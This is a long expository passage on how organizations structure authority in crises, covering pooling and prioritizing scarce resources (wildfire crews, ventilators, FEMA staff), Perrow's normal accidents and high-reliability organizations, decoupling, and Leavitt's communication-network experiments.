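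Copying can eliminate the differences that make comparison possible. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms searching for good combinations of 48 choices. Copying the best firm reduced the differences among firms more than twice as much as choosing from a shared list of practices according to local fit. Requiring every firm to adopt the most widely supported practice lowered performance. When the researchers completely changed which combinations performed well halfway through, fewer than one in twelve of the listed practices lost support, although the list had become much less useful. If the infection in the port city changes, continued use of the same method by all forty schools is no evidence that it still works.

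### When the first failure is too costly

The case for experimenting holds only if the city can survive a failed experiment and the failure stays where it started. Sah and Stiglitz explicitly assume that the result of one project doesn't depend much on the others. If one badly run school can infect the whole city, forty separate choices are much more dangerous, because the chance that at least one school chooses wrongly is 1 − 0.7⁴⁰, or almost 100%, compared with 30% if one office chooses for them all.

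Comparison is also too slow when a failure spreads before anyone can see it. If symptoms take six days to appear and infections double every two days, an outbreak is eight times as large by the time the schools can compare their results. Errors can also spread unnoticed among AI agents that build on one another's work. Comparison helps even less when choices are irreversible, since learning that a levee should have stayed intact doesn't restore the district that flooded behind it.

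A centre prevents such failures only if it chooses better than the units or stops the dangerous choices. If the mayor's office picks the wrong method, infection still spreads through the city. The city can sometimes make an experiment safe by containing it, for example by trying a new method in one school whose residents have no contact with those in other schools. If it can't contain the experiment, it could use computer models, past outbreaks or exercises to compare methods before anyone gets hurt. When failures spread quickly and nobody understands the connections well enough to predict them, the city faces what Perrow saw as conflicting demands for central control and local discretion.

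## Who should allocate scarce resources when several crises need them at once?

Crises can call for a central decision even if they never spread or interact, because they may need the same resources. An office that just divides the port city's twelve generators needs to know only how much good one more generator would do in each place. This is easier to learn than how to pump out a district or treat a patient, but it is still easy to get wrong.

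### Pooling and prioritizing

Sharing a stock of resources can help in two ways. *Pooling* lets regions manage with fewer resources in total, because they rarely all need them at once. *Prioritizing* sends resources to where they do the most good when there aren't enough.

Suppose three regions each have a 20% chance of needing ten fire crews in a given week, independently of the others. If they never lend crews, they need 30 in total. If they share 20, they run short only when all three have fires, which happens in 0.8% of weeks. If they share ten, they run short in 10.4% of weeks.

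This gain disappears if the fires always start at the same time, because the regions then need all 30 crews whenever they need any. Even if a heatwave starts fires in all three regions in only one week out of ten, and each region's overall risk is still 0.2, a stock of 20 crews falls short in about 10% of weeks instead of 0.8%.

For prioritizing, suppose two regions are burning and there are only four crews. The table shows how much each extra crew would add.

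| Region | 1st crew | 2nd crew | 3rd crew | 4th crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the four crews equally is worth 20, and sending them all to A, the worse fire, is worth 22. The best split, worth 24, is three to A and one to B. An allocator can find it by sending each crew in turn to the fire where it adds most, as long as each extra crew at a fire adds less than the one before. If B instead needed two crews to hold a fire line, the first crew there would add nothing and the second would add 14. The same method would then send all four to A for 22, although sending two to each would be worth 30.

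Pooling crews helps when regions need them at different times. Prioritizing can help even when every region is burning, provided some would benefit more than others. Pooling doesn't require a central office, since three regions that own 20 crews between them and always lend their idle ones run short as rarely as they would if one office controlled all 20. To prioritize, a person or a procedure has to compare the regions.

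### Ranking wildfires

In the United States, regional centres assign crews and aircraft to fires in their own areas. When a region runs out, the decision moves to a national centre in Boise, Idaho, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Wildfire Response Framework*. The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (NMAC) decides which needs come first. A national preparedness level from 1 to 5 shows how stretched the system is. At level 5, at least 80% of the country's firefighting personnel are already committed (Congressional Research Service, 2023). By then, quiet regions are close to the minimum they keep for new fires, according to the Boise centre's guide, *National Preparedness Levels* (NIFC, 2020).

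NMAC's *National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group Operating Plan* (2026) gives a vote to three federal fire organizations and the association of state foresters. Each of the nine regions sends an adviser who can't vote, so no region can vote to give itself more crews. The members decide by consensus, which could be slow, but a member can consent to a proposal while disagreeing with it. If a member doesn't answer a text message asking for a decision, the others count that as approval. At preparedness levels 4 and 5, the members meet at least once every weekday.

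Protecting human life comes first. After that, the members consider communities and natural resources, the ability to attack new fires early, cost, and several other criteria. The plan does not weight these criteria, so the members have to judge how many homes in one region justify leaving another region with fewer crews for new fires.

The rules get stricter as resources run out. When NMAC raised the level to 5 in September 2024, its *Incident Management Team Rationale* (2024) required regions to justify requests for the teams that manage complex fires. Regions also needed NMAC's approval to assign these teams, even their own, except to new fires that imminently threatened life and property.

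The 2026 wildfire season tested the system again. In July, fire managers were moving crews, engines and aircraft to high-risk areas before fires started, as *Busy wildfire season tests US fire bosses as they juggle resources* (ABC News, 2026) reported. The country was at preparedness level 5 by the end of the month, and *The U.S. Is Now At Its Worst Level of Wildfire Preparedness* (Shah, 2026) warned that federal agencies might not be able to address every new fire. In August, *Firefighting resources are 'critically low' in record fire year* (Rahim, 2026) cited memos showing that a federal group couldn't meet all requests and expected no immediate relief. *Firefighters sound alarm as US faces critical staffing shortage* (Canon, 2026) reported that key leadership roles were also going unfilled.

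A national ranking can move crews to more valuable work, but it can't make up for a national shortage of crews. The number of homes the ranking saves is also hard to estimate, because nobody can rerun the same season without it.

### Sharing ventilators

Pooling ventilators among American states could have helped in spring 2020, even though COVID-19 had reached all of them, because their cases peaked at different times. Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020) estimated in *From predictions to prescriptions* that the country had more ventilators in April than its COVID-19 patients would need, although some states faced shortages. In their model, states could eliminate the shortages by lending one another no more than 10% of their ventilators at any time. The model's largest transfers went from Ohio, Pennsylvania and North Carolina to New York and New Jersey. The states didn't need the federal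 stockpile, though using it would have meant fewer transfers between them.

Chicago Booth's *States Could Save Lives by Sharing Ventilators with Each Other* describes Dan Adelman's estimates, which assume that no state would lend ventilators before its own peak. In his model, distributing the federal stockpile once would save 6,000 to 14,000 lives, depending on demand. Moving the stockpile again as needs changed would save 7,000 to 22,000, and moving hospitals' own ventilators as well would raise the upper figure to 28,000. Continuing to move ventilators would therefore save about 1,000 more lives if demand was low and 14,000 more if it was high. The high-demand plan involved more than 18,000 moves.

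*A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) models FEMA, the federal disaster agency, moving ventilators between states, and shows how the benefit depends on what the states have to spare. The table gives the results for severe demand. A ventilator-day of shortage means one patient going without a ventilator for one day.

| Share of states' ventilators that other patients need | Shortage if states lend none of their own | Shortage if they lend up to a quarter of the rest | Reduction |
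|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,966 | 350 | 98% |
| 60% | 53,698 | 34,218 | 36% |
| 75% | 173,004 | 157,319 | 9% |

Sharing prevents about 15,700 ventilator-days of shortage in the bottom row, slightly more than the 14,600 in the top row. The percentage of the shortage it prevents is far smaller in the bottom row because the total shortage is much larger.

These studies estimate what sharing could have achieved. States made only isolated transfers through April, according to Bertsimas and colleagues. The results also depend heavily on forecasts, and Adelman used projections whose accuracy others had questioned. Still, buying more ventilators wasn't a quick alternative. The first 6,190 from new federal contracts were due by 8 May, when cases might already have peaked, according to KFF Health News' *Federal Ventilator Program Would Allow Hospitals To Send Unused Machines*.

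### Federal disaster staff in 2017

Hurricane Harvey struck Texas on 25 August 2017, Irma hit the Caribbean and Florida in September, and Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September. Wildfires in California followed. FEMA could send much of its disaster workforce anywhere in the country, so it had the shared stock of staff that pooling requires.

FEMA had too few staff for the crises that arrived close together in 2017. According to its review of that year's hurricane season (FEMA, 2018), the agency had estimated that it needed 16,305 disaster staff to handle two incidents of the most serious kind and several smaller ones. It had 10,683 in August, and five of the most serious incidents occurred that year. When Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico, all 16 of FEMA's incident management teams were already deployed.

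The order in which the hurricanes arrived largely determined which areas got FEMA's most experienced staff. In Federal Times' *How FEMA’s tough 2017 lessons are informing disaster response*, Chris Currie of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, says most of FEMA's highly trained staff had already gone to Texas and Florida when Hurricane Maria hit, and the agency couldn't quickly move them. The same problem delayed FEMA's deployments to the California wildfires, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA’s 2017 Disaster* (2018).

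GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* found that 18 of FEMA's 23 specialist groups had no more than a quarter of their staff available when Hurricane Maria struck. Staff listed as available turned down 30% of deployment requests for Harvey, 43% for Irma and 48% for Maria. FEMA officials attributed the Maria figure partly to fatigue and the harsh conditions in Puerto Rico. A central office may therefore be unable to send some of the people it counts as part of its workforce.

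FEMA did set priorities by closing or handing over nine field offices that were working on recovery from earlier disasters, which released 298 people. It sent 182 of them to the hurricanes within 15 days and 60 more within three months. It also brought in thousands of local hires and volunteers from other federal agencies. But at the peak in October, 54% of the deployed staff didn't hold FEMA's "Qualified" title for their roles, according to GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018).

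Whether the crises have one cause or several, pooling depends on whether their needs overlap in time. The pandemic peaked at different times in different states, so states could have covered for one another, but separate hurricanes struck too close together for FEMA to shift resources between them.

An allocator also has to decide how much to hold back for a crisis that hasn't started. In the earlier example, the third crew in region A adds 5. Suppose that crew couldn't return in time if a fire broke out in region C, where it would add 9. Holding it in reserve is then worthwhile only if the chance of that fire is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the crew would add only 1 in A, a chance above 1/9, or about 11%, is enough. NMAC makes a similar judgment when it weighs current fires against the ability to attack new ones.

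The problem persists. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) reports that only 4% of FEMA's incident staff were available on 1 November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. FEMA lost almost a tenth of its employees in the first five months of 2025.

### How allocation goes wrong

Agencies have reasons to exaggerate to a central office, and scarcity gives them another. Suppose three agencies each need six of the twelve generators, and the mayor's office divides them in proportion to requests. If all three are honest, each gets four. If one asks for twelve, it gets six and the others get three each. If all three ask for twelve, each gets four again, but the office can no longer tell how many each agency needs.

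In 2020, New York ordered 17,000 ventilators, while an earlier version of the model by Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that the state would need 7,600 to 9,200 more at the peak. The large order may have been a precaution, because the state expected to receive only 2,500 in the next two weeks and its officials had to plan for forecasts that might prove too low. An allocator would find it hard to tell such caution from exaggeration. NMAC requires a written justification, which makes exaggeration more work, but the exception for imminent threats gives regions a reason to describe threats as imminent.

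Hoarding can do more damage than refusing to lend. In the top row of the ventilator table, each state keeps a safety stock of 1.25 times its current need. When Mehrotra and colleagues raised the multiple to three, the shortage with sharing rose from 350 ventilator-days to 25,576. The shortage was smaller, at 14,966, when states lent none of their own ventilators but returned federal ones more quickly. States keep spare ventilators to protect their residents against a bad forecast, so an allocator that wants the spares has to promise credibly to return them.

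Outdated information can make prioritizing worse than splitting resources equally. Suppose the wind changes overnight and regions A and B swap places in the table. An office that still sends three crews to A and one to B gets 13, while an equal split would get 20. To beat an equal split, the office has to identify the worse fire correctly at least 64% of the time. In Puerto Rico, Maria knocked out 95% of cell towers, and officials had trouble learning what people needed and where. FEMA's information about its own staff was also unreliable. In all 14 of GAO's focus groups with incident staff who used the qualification system, participants had worked with people who were listed as qualified but couldn't do their jobs effectively.

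People may agree on the facts and still disagree about whose losses count. Van Beusekom (2020), in *Only half of US states have ventilator allocation guidelines*, reported that only 26 states had public guidelines for rationing ventilators and their advice varied widely. A national office would have had to choose among these standards or let a patient's chances depend on which state they were in.

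Some of these disputes don't affect the allocation. In the fire example, three crews to A and one to B remains the best split whether B's losses count a third as much as A's or five times as much. A group like NMAC could check whether different weights would change the split before arguing about which weights to use. This check would probably help less with ventilators, because two patients may need the last machine almost equally.

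### Lending, prices and auctions

Regions can also move resources without an allocator. Under a mutual-aid agreement, they promise to help one another, usually in return for payment or later help. Suppose A and B have two crews each. B's second crew adds 1 at home and would add 5 in A, so both regions gain if A borrows it in return for something worth between 1 and 5. That one loan produces the best split, and neither region has to give up authority over its crews.

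During the 2017 hurricanes, American states shared staff and supplies in this way through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. For ventilators, the American Hospital Association (AHA), several hospital systems and FEMA set up a shared online inventory, the Dynamic Ventilator Reserve, which the AHA's *Study* (2020) mentions. When President Trump announced a lending programme for hospitals in April 2020, it covered about 4,000 of the hospitals' roughly 62,000 ventilators.

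Lending works best when one region is in trouble and its neighbours aren't. If many regions need help, a lender hears from whoever calls first and may never learn who needs the crew most. Lenders may also keep everything because they expect to need it next. A central office can compare all the requests and, if it has the authority, order a reluctant region to lend.

Prices are another way to compare needs without collecting everyone's information. In the fire example, if crews cost 2 each, A hires three and B hires one, the best split. But somebody has to find that price. If crews cost 4 each, one stays idle, and if they cost 0.5, the regions want six when there are only four. An auction avoids this by selling exactly four, but it takes time and favours regions with money. A has the worse fire, but if it can afford only two crews, the total falls back to 20. In 2020, states competed to buy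 ventilators from manufacturers. Such competition may eventually encourage production, but until more ventilators arrive, it mainly determines who gets them and raises the price for everyone.

The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with direct orders in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A planner who knows what everything costs can get the same result either way. If the planner is unsure of the costs, an ordered quantity may turn out to be too expensive, while an offered price may bring in too much or too little. Let *B* be how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls as supply grows, *C* how quickly the cost of one more unit rises, and *σ*² the variance of the planner's uncertainty about that cost. When benefits and costs change at steady rates, the expected advantage of offering a price is

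*σ*²(*C* − *B*) / (2*C*²).

For example, NMAC might need quiet regions to lend crews for a fire line that requires ten. Nine crews can't hold the line and an eleventh adds little, so *B* is large. NMAC also doesn't know how much risk each region would run by lending. If *B* is three times *C*, offering a payment for each crew causes nine times the expected loss of ordering a fixed number, but only a ninth as much as ordering if *C* is three times *B*. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, where too few aircraft would be disastrous and extra ones useless.

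Many emergencies have thresholds like these, which favours fixing the total directly. Weitzman's result doesn't mean that the centre should also choose which regions supply the crews. NMAC could order ten crews in all and let the regions trade the obligation to supply them, so that those with the least to lose at home send the most.

### Allocation without command

Most of the evidence from wildfires, ventilators and hurricanes concerns where resources go, so it supports a central allocator more than a central commander. Under its operating plan, NMAC sets priorities among regions and distributes crews and equipment, but its listed duties don't include deciding how to fight each fire. A ventilator allocator also doesn't need to tell doctors how to treat their patients.

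Allocating resources is harder to separate from deciding how to use them when an agency's needs depend on its response. If the flood agency needs six generators to pump out a district but only two to evacuate it, an office that provides two has effectively ordered an evacuation. The office would do better to ask what the agency could achieve with two and with six, compare both answers with the other agencies' needs, and let the agency decide how to use its share.

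A central office doesn't have to hold the whole stock either. Mehrotra and colleagues mention an earlier study of influenza planning in Texas, in which the best plans tended to store ventilators locally, even though a central stock could be sent wherever it was needed. Local stocks are also useful when communications fail or the central office is overloaded. The port city could give each agency three generators for the first hours and keep the last three in reserve, so the mayor's office would only have to allocate the reserve.

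## Can any structure handle crises that are both fast-spreading and unpredictable?

Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a paper he wrote on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that some systems need central control and local discretion at the same time, and that an organization can't fully provide both. He called an accident "normal" if it follows from the way a system is built and will happen eventually, even if everyone tries hard to prevent it, though it may be very rare.

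### Hidden links and fast ones

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* lists other signs of tight coupling besides the lack of time and slack. The steps have to happen in a fixed order, only one method works, and engineers have to build in any buffers and substitutes beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can often find these on the spot. For example, a university whose lecturer falls ill can hire a substitute or move the course to the spring.

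*Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand at the time. It often arises because two parts happen to be close together, because one component serves several others, or because instruments show the state of the system only indirectly. Perrow calls interactions *linear* when they are expected or at least visible. Most interactions are linear even in complex systems, so complex and linear systems differ in degree.

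One of Perrow's examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The wreck cut the hull just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, but the water spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door and heard three nearly empty gas tanks behind it burst in the heat. They thought the oil was producing explosive gas, so they gave up on that part of the ship.

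At Three Mile Island, the interactions were both hidden and fast. Two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started but moved no water, because somebody had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. These failures occurred within 13 seconds, according to a university course's *Book Review Normal Accidents*. The operators thought there was too much water in part of the cooling system and cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do, which made the accident worse. Perrow writes that more than half the core melted, and that all of it could have melted without the insight of somebody who arrived about two hours later.

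### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow sorted systems into four groups and asked which structure suits each.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways: centralize | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: conflicting demands |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices: either structure works | Universities, research firms: decentralize |

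Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need centralization because events move fast along a fixed path and only people at the top of the organization can see the whole system. Staff usually have no time to ask headquarters what to do, so headquarters has to decide beforehand and drill everyone in the response. Complex systems need decentralization because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of several small failures interacting in a new way. When a system is both tightly coupled and complex, the drilled response may be wrong, and local improvisation may disrupt somebody else's work before anyone can correct it.

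An example with invented figures illustrates the conflict. Suppose contaminated water enters the port city's mains, and operators at three valves must each decide whether to close theirs. The shelters' water stays clean only if all three choose correctly. If they follow a rule from the mayor's office, they all choose correctly when the rule fits the situation and fail when it doesn't. If they use their own judgment and can't consult one another, each is right 80% of the time, so all three are right 51% of the time. In a loosely coupled system, they can see their mistakes and try once more using their own judgment.

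| | Familiar problem: the rule fits 95% of the time | Unfamiliar problem: the rule fits 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **No time for a second attempt** | Rule 95%, own judgment 51% | Rule 40%, own judgment 51% |
| **Time for a second attempt** | Rule 98%, own judgment 88% | Rule 71%, own judgment 88% |

The table gives the chance that the water stays clean. When the problem is unfamiliar and there is no second attempt, the better structure still fails almost half the time.

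The operators might do better by following the rule when it fits and using their own judgment when it doesn't. If all three could immediately recognize which situation they were in, they would succeed 71% of the time without a second attempt. But they may not recognize it, or only one of them may. If that operator leaves a valve open while the other two follow the rule, the contaminated water may get through even though the operator was right that the rule didn't fit.

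Perrow found that risky systems generally erred toward centralization, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He saw no clear way out of the dilemma except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

### Shifting authority on aircraft carriers

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and later Karl Weick thought some organizations were already managing what Perrow considered difficult. Their group, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, studied *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They argued that an organization can keep a formal hierarchy and still let the people with the relevant expertise take over decisions when danger rises.

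*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, which have a steep formal hierarchy. But during flight operations, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has a duty to stop flights immediately if something looks unsafe. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't punish the sailor for being wrong. Officers from different units plan the next day's flights through constant argument and negotiation, and a superior rarely has to settle a dispute by order. The researchers thought the stable ranks made this informality easier, since nobody had to fight over status.

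The crew also check one another's work. Each landing aircraft catches a cable, and the crew have to set the engines that control the cables to suit that aircraft's weight. As many as a dozen people listen to the settings over the ship's communication system and react when they hear something unexpected. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise. These involved about a million settings, and there was no record of a setting error causing the loss of an aircraft.

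All this takes a lot of practice. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, and Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to one huge school. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks, the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Similar practice could help the valve operators too. If it raised each operator's accuracy from 80% to 95%, their chance of solving an unfamiliar problem without a second attempt would rise from 51% to 86%. But the port city's agencies may work together on a serious emergency only once in ten years, and they would find it hard to practise for a crisis nobody has imagined.

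The researchers found more stability in air traffic control. Controllers are carefully selected, train for a long time, and stay in their jobs longer than sailors do. Their equipment seldom changes. They also follow fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, that leave a wide margin for error.

These studies are better evidence that organizations can shift authority than that doing so makes them safer. The researchers chose organizations for their good records, and organizations with poor records may use the same practices. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and only seven in 2015, but aircraft, equipment and training all changed over those six decades. The practices can also break down quickly. Before the submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat, two crew members failed to question their commander's actions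 even though their jobs required it, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003).

### The Incident Command System

The Incident Command System, which firefighters developed in the 1970s to manage forest fires, combines central control with local discretion. The US Department of Homeland Security later adopted it for emergencies at all levels of government, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*. Nash's *The Incident Command System* explains that it gives agencies that don't normally work together a common hierarchy and standard procedures.

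One incident commander sets the objectives. Separate sections carry out the response, plan the next steps, obtain supplies and handle the money. The first officer to arrive can begin as commander and do all these jobs, then hand them over one at a time as others arrive. The structure grows with the emergency, but people from different agencies know in advance what each position does.

In a 2001 paper, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined how a fire department using the incident command system could be so flexible when the system was so bureaucratic. They attributed this partly to the department's ability to add positions, move people between roles, and let someone with the right expertise guide a decision without changing the formal chain of command. Firefighters could also improvise, but within limits that kept their actions compatible with everyone else's. Officers worked to maintain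 a shared picture of the incident so crews could judge how their improvisation would affect the others.

In the port city, the mayor's office might set the objective of keeping the shelters' water clean, let operators choose how to use their valves, and require them to announce any departure from the rule. This would help with the mixture described above, since the other operators would learn when one had stopped following the rule. But the announcement would still take a few minutes, which a very tightly coupled system might not allow.

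Bigley and Roberts also observed that when a response wasn't working, the department could pull back and try a different approach. A crew that leaves a burning house may lose the house, but it gains time to think. Nobody can abandon a nuclear core in the same way, because someone has to keep removing heat for days after the chain reaction stops. The Incident Command System is therefore a good compromise for many emergencies, but its success depends partly on the kind of emergency.

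### Are these systems really tightly coupled?

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize both sides of this debate, mainly for not defining coupling carefully. Engineers distinguish several kinds, such as coupling in time, in control and in data, but Perrow gave each industry a single label, even though two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. For example, he classified space missions as tightly coupled, while Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs.

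Perrow had admitted part of the problem in a footnote, where he wrote that he might have inferred each system's coupling and complexity from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If air traffic control had few accidents, one might conclude that it "must" be loosely coupled and then look for evidence. The theory would then explain the accident record with a classification that came from that record. To test the theory, someone would have to measure coupling without knowing the accident record.

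Leveson and colleagues also argue that the theory predicts the wrong accident rates. Commercial aircraft are supposedly in the most dangerous group but have a very good safety record, while mining ranks lower on Perrow's chart but has historically been very dangerous. I find this less convincing than their point about definitions, because Perrow's theory is about accidents caused by unexpected interactions, and he attributed most mining accidents to the failure of single components. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing, a category Perrow rated as safer, but he put chemical plants in the same group as nuclear plants.

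The most useful part of their critique is the account of air traffic control, which they say is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and handle each stage of a flight separately, with strict limits on how one controller hands an aircraft to another. Different kinds of aircraft have their own airspace. If a controller makes a mistake, the distance between aircraft usually leaves time to correct it. Perrow wouldn't have disagreed, since he thought separation rules and narrow routes had made the system less tightly coupled. So air traffic control provides little evidence that shifting authority works under tight coupling.

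Leveson and colleagues make a similar argument about aircraft carriers. In peacetime, a carrier can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. A junior sailor can stop a landing but can't order one, and stopping a landing is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around the ship. Breaking off a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots can't see the whole traffic pattern, so making each of them more careful won't fix the problem. The airport has to change its procedures or build runways that don't cross.

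Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) say in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. This is compatible with the Berkeley group's figures on cable settings, because an aircraft can crash even when the crew has set the cables correctly.

It is also not enough for each person to do their own job well. Before a ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, different people made decisions about the ship, harbour, cargo and timetable. Each decision may have been reasonable in its own context, but together they led to the accident. A valve operator in the port city who can see only one street has the same problem. Leveson and colleagues conclude that people who improvise need information about the whole system, unless its designers have separated the parts well enough for local decisions to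 have only local effects.

### Buying time

If coupling is partly a design choice, a city can try to loosen it instead of accepting the worst cell of Perrow's table and arguing about who should be in charge. In the valve example, switching from the rule to the operators' own judgment raises the chance of success with an unfamiliar problem from 40% to 51%. Giving the operators time for a second attempt raises it to 88%. The city could also separate the three parts of the network, so that a wrong choice at one valve contaminates only a third of the shelters. Each part would then be safe 80% of the time, whatever the other operators did.

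Buffers also make it possible to use the centre again. In the earlier model, the mayor's office settles ten questions a day on average, and the waterworks can only use an answer that arrives before its clean water runs out. The table shows how often the answer arrives in time with tanks of different sizes, ignoring the time needed to carry it out.

| Clean water in the tank | Answer in time, if the office gets 3 questions a day | Answer in time, if it gets 9 a day |
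|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 4% |
| 12 hours | 97% | 39% |
| 36 hours | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| 72 hours | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If the waterworks has only an hour's water in reserve, it has to act alone or follow a rule, but with 36 hours' worth it can usually wait for the mayor's office, even when the office is handling three crises. Galbraith's slack therefore also gives the centre time to answer the questions that still reach it.

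Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, favours dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one doesn't cascade into the next. Engineers can test a module separately, and its staff can try their own improvements. The modules still need some connections, and Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposes monitoring them. A city might let its two power districts share electricity through one line, with an operator who can disconnect it if one district starts to fail.

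A safe way to stop is another form of decoupling. If the tank is full, any waterworks employee can close the intake without asking anyone, and somebody who can see the whole network can decide when to reopen it. But if the tank is empty and the hospital needs the water, closing the intake is also dangerous, so the employee may need to know about the hospital first.

Some coupling comes from nature. The mayor can't change how quickly a virus multiplies, and every power reactor produces heat after it shuts down. But people still choose how to contain these processes and what to put near them, so a city that can't slow a flood can still build its next substation on a hill.

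### What decoupling costs

A city can estimate the most it should pay for a tank. Suppose the tank gives the valve operators their second attempt, raising their chance of success from 51% to 88%. If the city expects one such emergency every 20 years and a failure would do $500 million of harm, the tank is worth up to about $9 million a year. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the frequency or the harm in advance.

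Separation also reduces a system's capacity. If aircraft approach a runway at 150 miles an hour and five miles apart, one lands every two minutes, or 30 an hour. At three miles apart, 50 could land. But if one aircraft is flying 30 miles an hour faster than the one ahead, the controller has ten minutes to notice at the wider spacing and six at the narrower one. Perrow describes a similar trade-off between Canadian reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving, and the more efficient American ones. Dulac and colleagues, however, think simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

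Separating parts of a system so that crises can't spread between them may also keep those parts from helping one another. Regions that keep separate fire crews, for example, lose the savings from pooling. If the port city permanently splits its power network, a blackout can't spread from one half to the other, but the halves also can't share spare electricity.

Some safety measures make a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A backup pump may give a waterworks more time, but if it draws power from the same substation as the main pump, it creates a connection that the operators may forget. Backups can also encourage people to take more risks. Leveson and colleagues say that the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather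 relied too much on a second set of seals, which failed along with the first.

Organizations also face pressure to use up their buffers. An airline wants more landings, and a finance department may see a full tank as wasted money. Perrow cites American banking, where rules from the 1930s kept commercial and investment banking apart until 1999. He argues that combining them concentrated the system and increased its risks before the 2008 financial crisis, although he also blames fraud and ignored warnings.

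Perrow thought some systems, including existing nuclear plants, couldn't be divided into modules and were dangerous enough to abandon. A city can't abandon its water supply or hospitals. It can only decide how much to pay for separation and spare capacity, and it has to decide before the emergency because there isn't time to build a tank when a flood is coming.

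## What have controlled experiments with people and AI agents shown?

Much of the evidence about organizational structure comes from simulated firms, or from real organizations whose success had many possible causes. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give many groups the same task and change only who may talk to whom, or who decides. Psychologists began running these experiments with small groups of people in the 1940s, and computer scientists now run them with teams of AI agents.

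### Wheels and circles

Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out how to describe a group's communication network mathematically. Harold Leavitt, a doctoral student there, then tested how different networks affect a group's work in his thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), and published the results in a 1951 article. He seated 100 undergraduates in groups of five around a partitioned table. Each student had a card showing five of six symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find it by passing written notes through slots, and a round ended when all five had given an answer.

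Leavitt controlled which students could write to each other by opening different slots for different groups. In a *wheel*, four students could write only to a fifth at the centre. In a *circle*, each student could write to two neighbours. A *chain* was a circle with one link closed. In a *Y*, three students could write to the centre, and the remaining student could reach it only through one of those three. Five groups used each pattern, and each group completed fifteen rounds.

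| Pattern | Fastest correct round (seconds) | Fewest messages in a correct round | Errors in the last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.4 | 19.6 | 7.6 |
| Chain | 53.2 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Y | 35.4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Wheel | 32.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |

The figures are averages per group. Any group of five can solve the problem with eight messages, four to collect the information in one place and four to send out the answer. Every wheel group did so at least once, and no circle group ever did.

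The circle did poorly even though in theory it was the fastest pattern. Its members can swap information at the same time and finish in three steps, while some other patterns need as many as five. But the circle groups never settled on a system, and most of their members just kept sending messages until they could work out the answer. The wheel groups had usually organized themselves by the fourth or fifth round, since a wheel leaves little to decide about who should do what. The circle did worse partly because its members had to design their own organization while doing the task. When Leavitt asked how the groups could improve, circle members mostly suggested planning or organizing.

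The evidence on speed is weaker than the table suggests. Times varied so much that Leavitt doubted he had really tested speed, and the wheel was clearly faster than the circle only when he compared each group's fastest round.

The wheel also had problems. In one group, the student at the centre mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on to everybody, which ruined several early rounds. Students at the edge of a wheel enjoyed the work less than those at the centre. Circle groups made more errors but corrected 61% of them, a larger share than groups in any other pattern.

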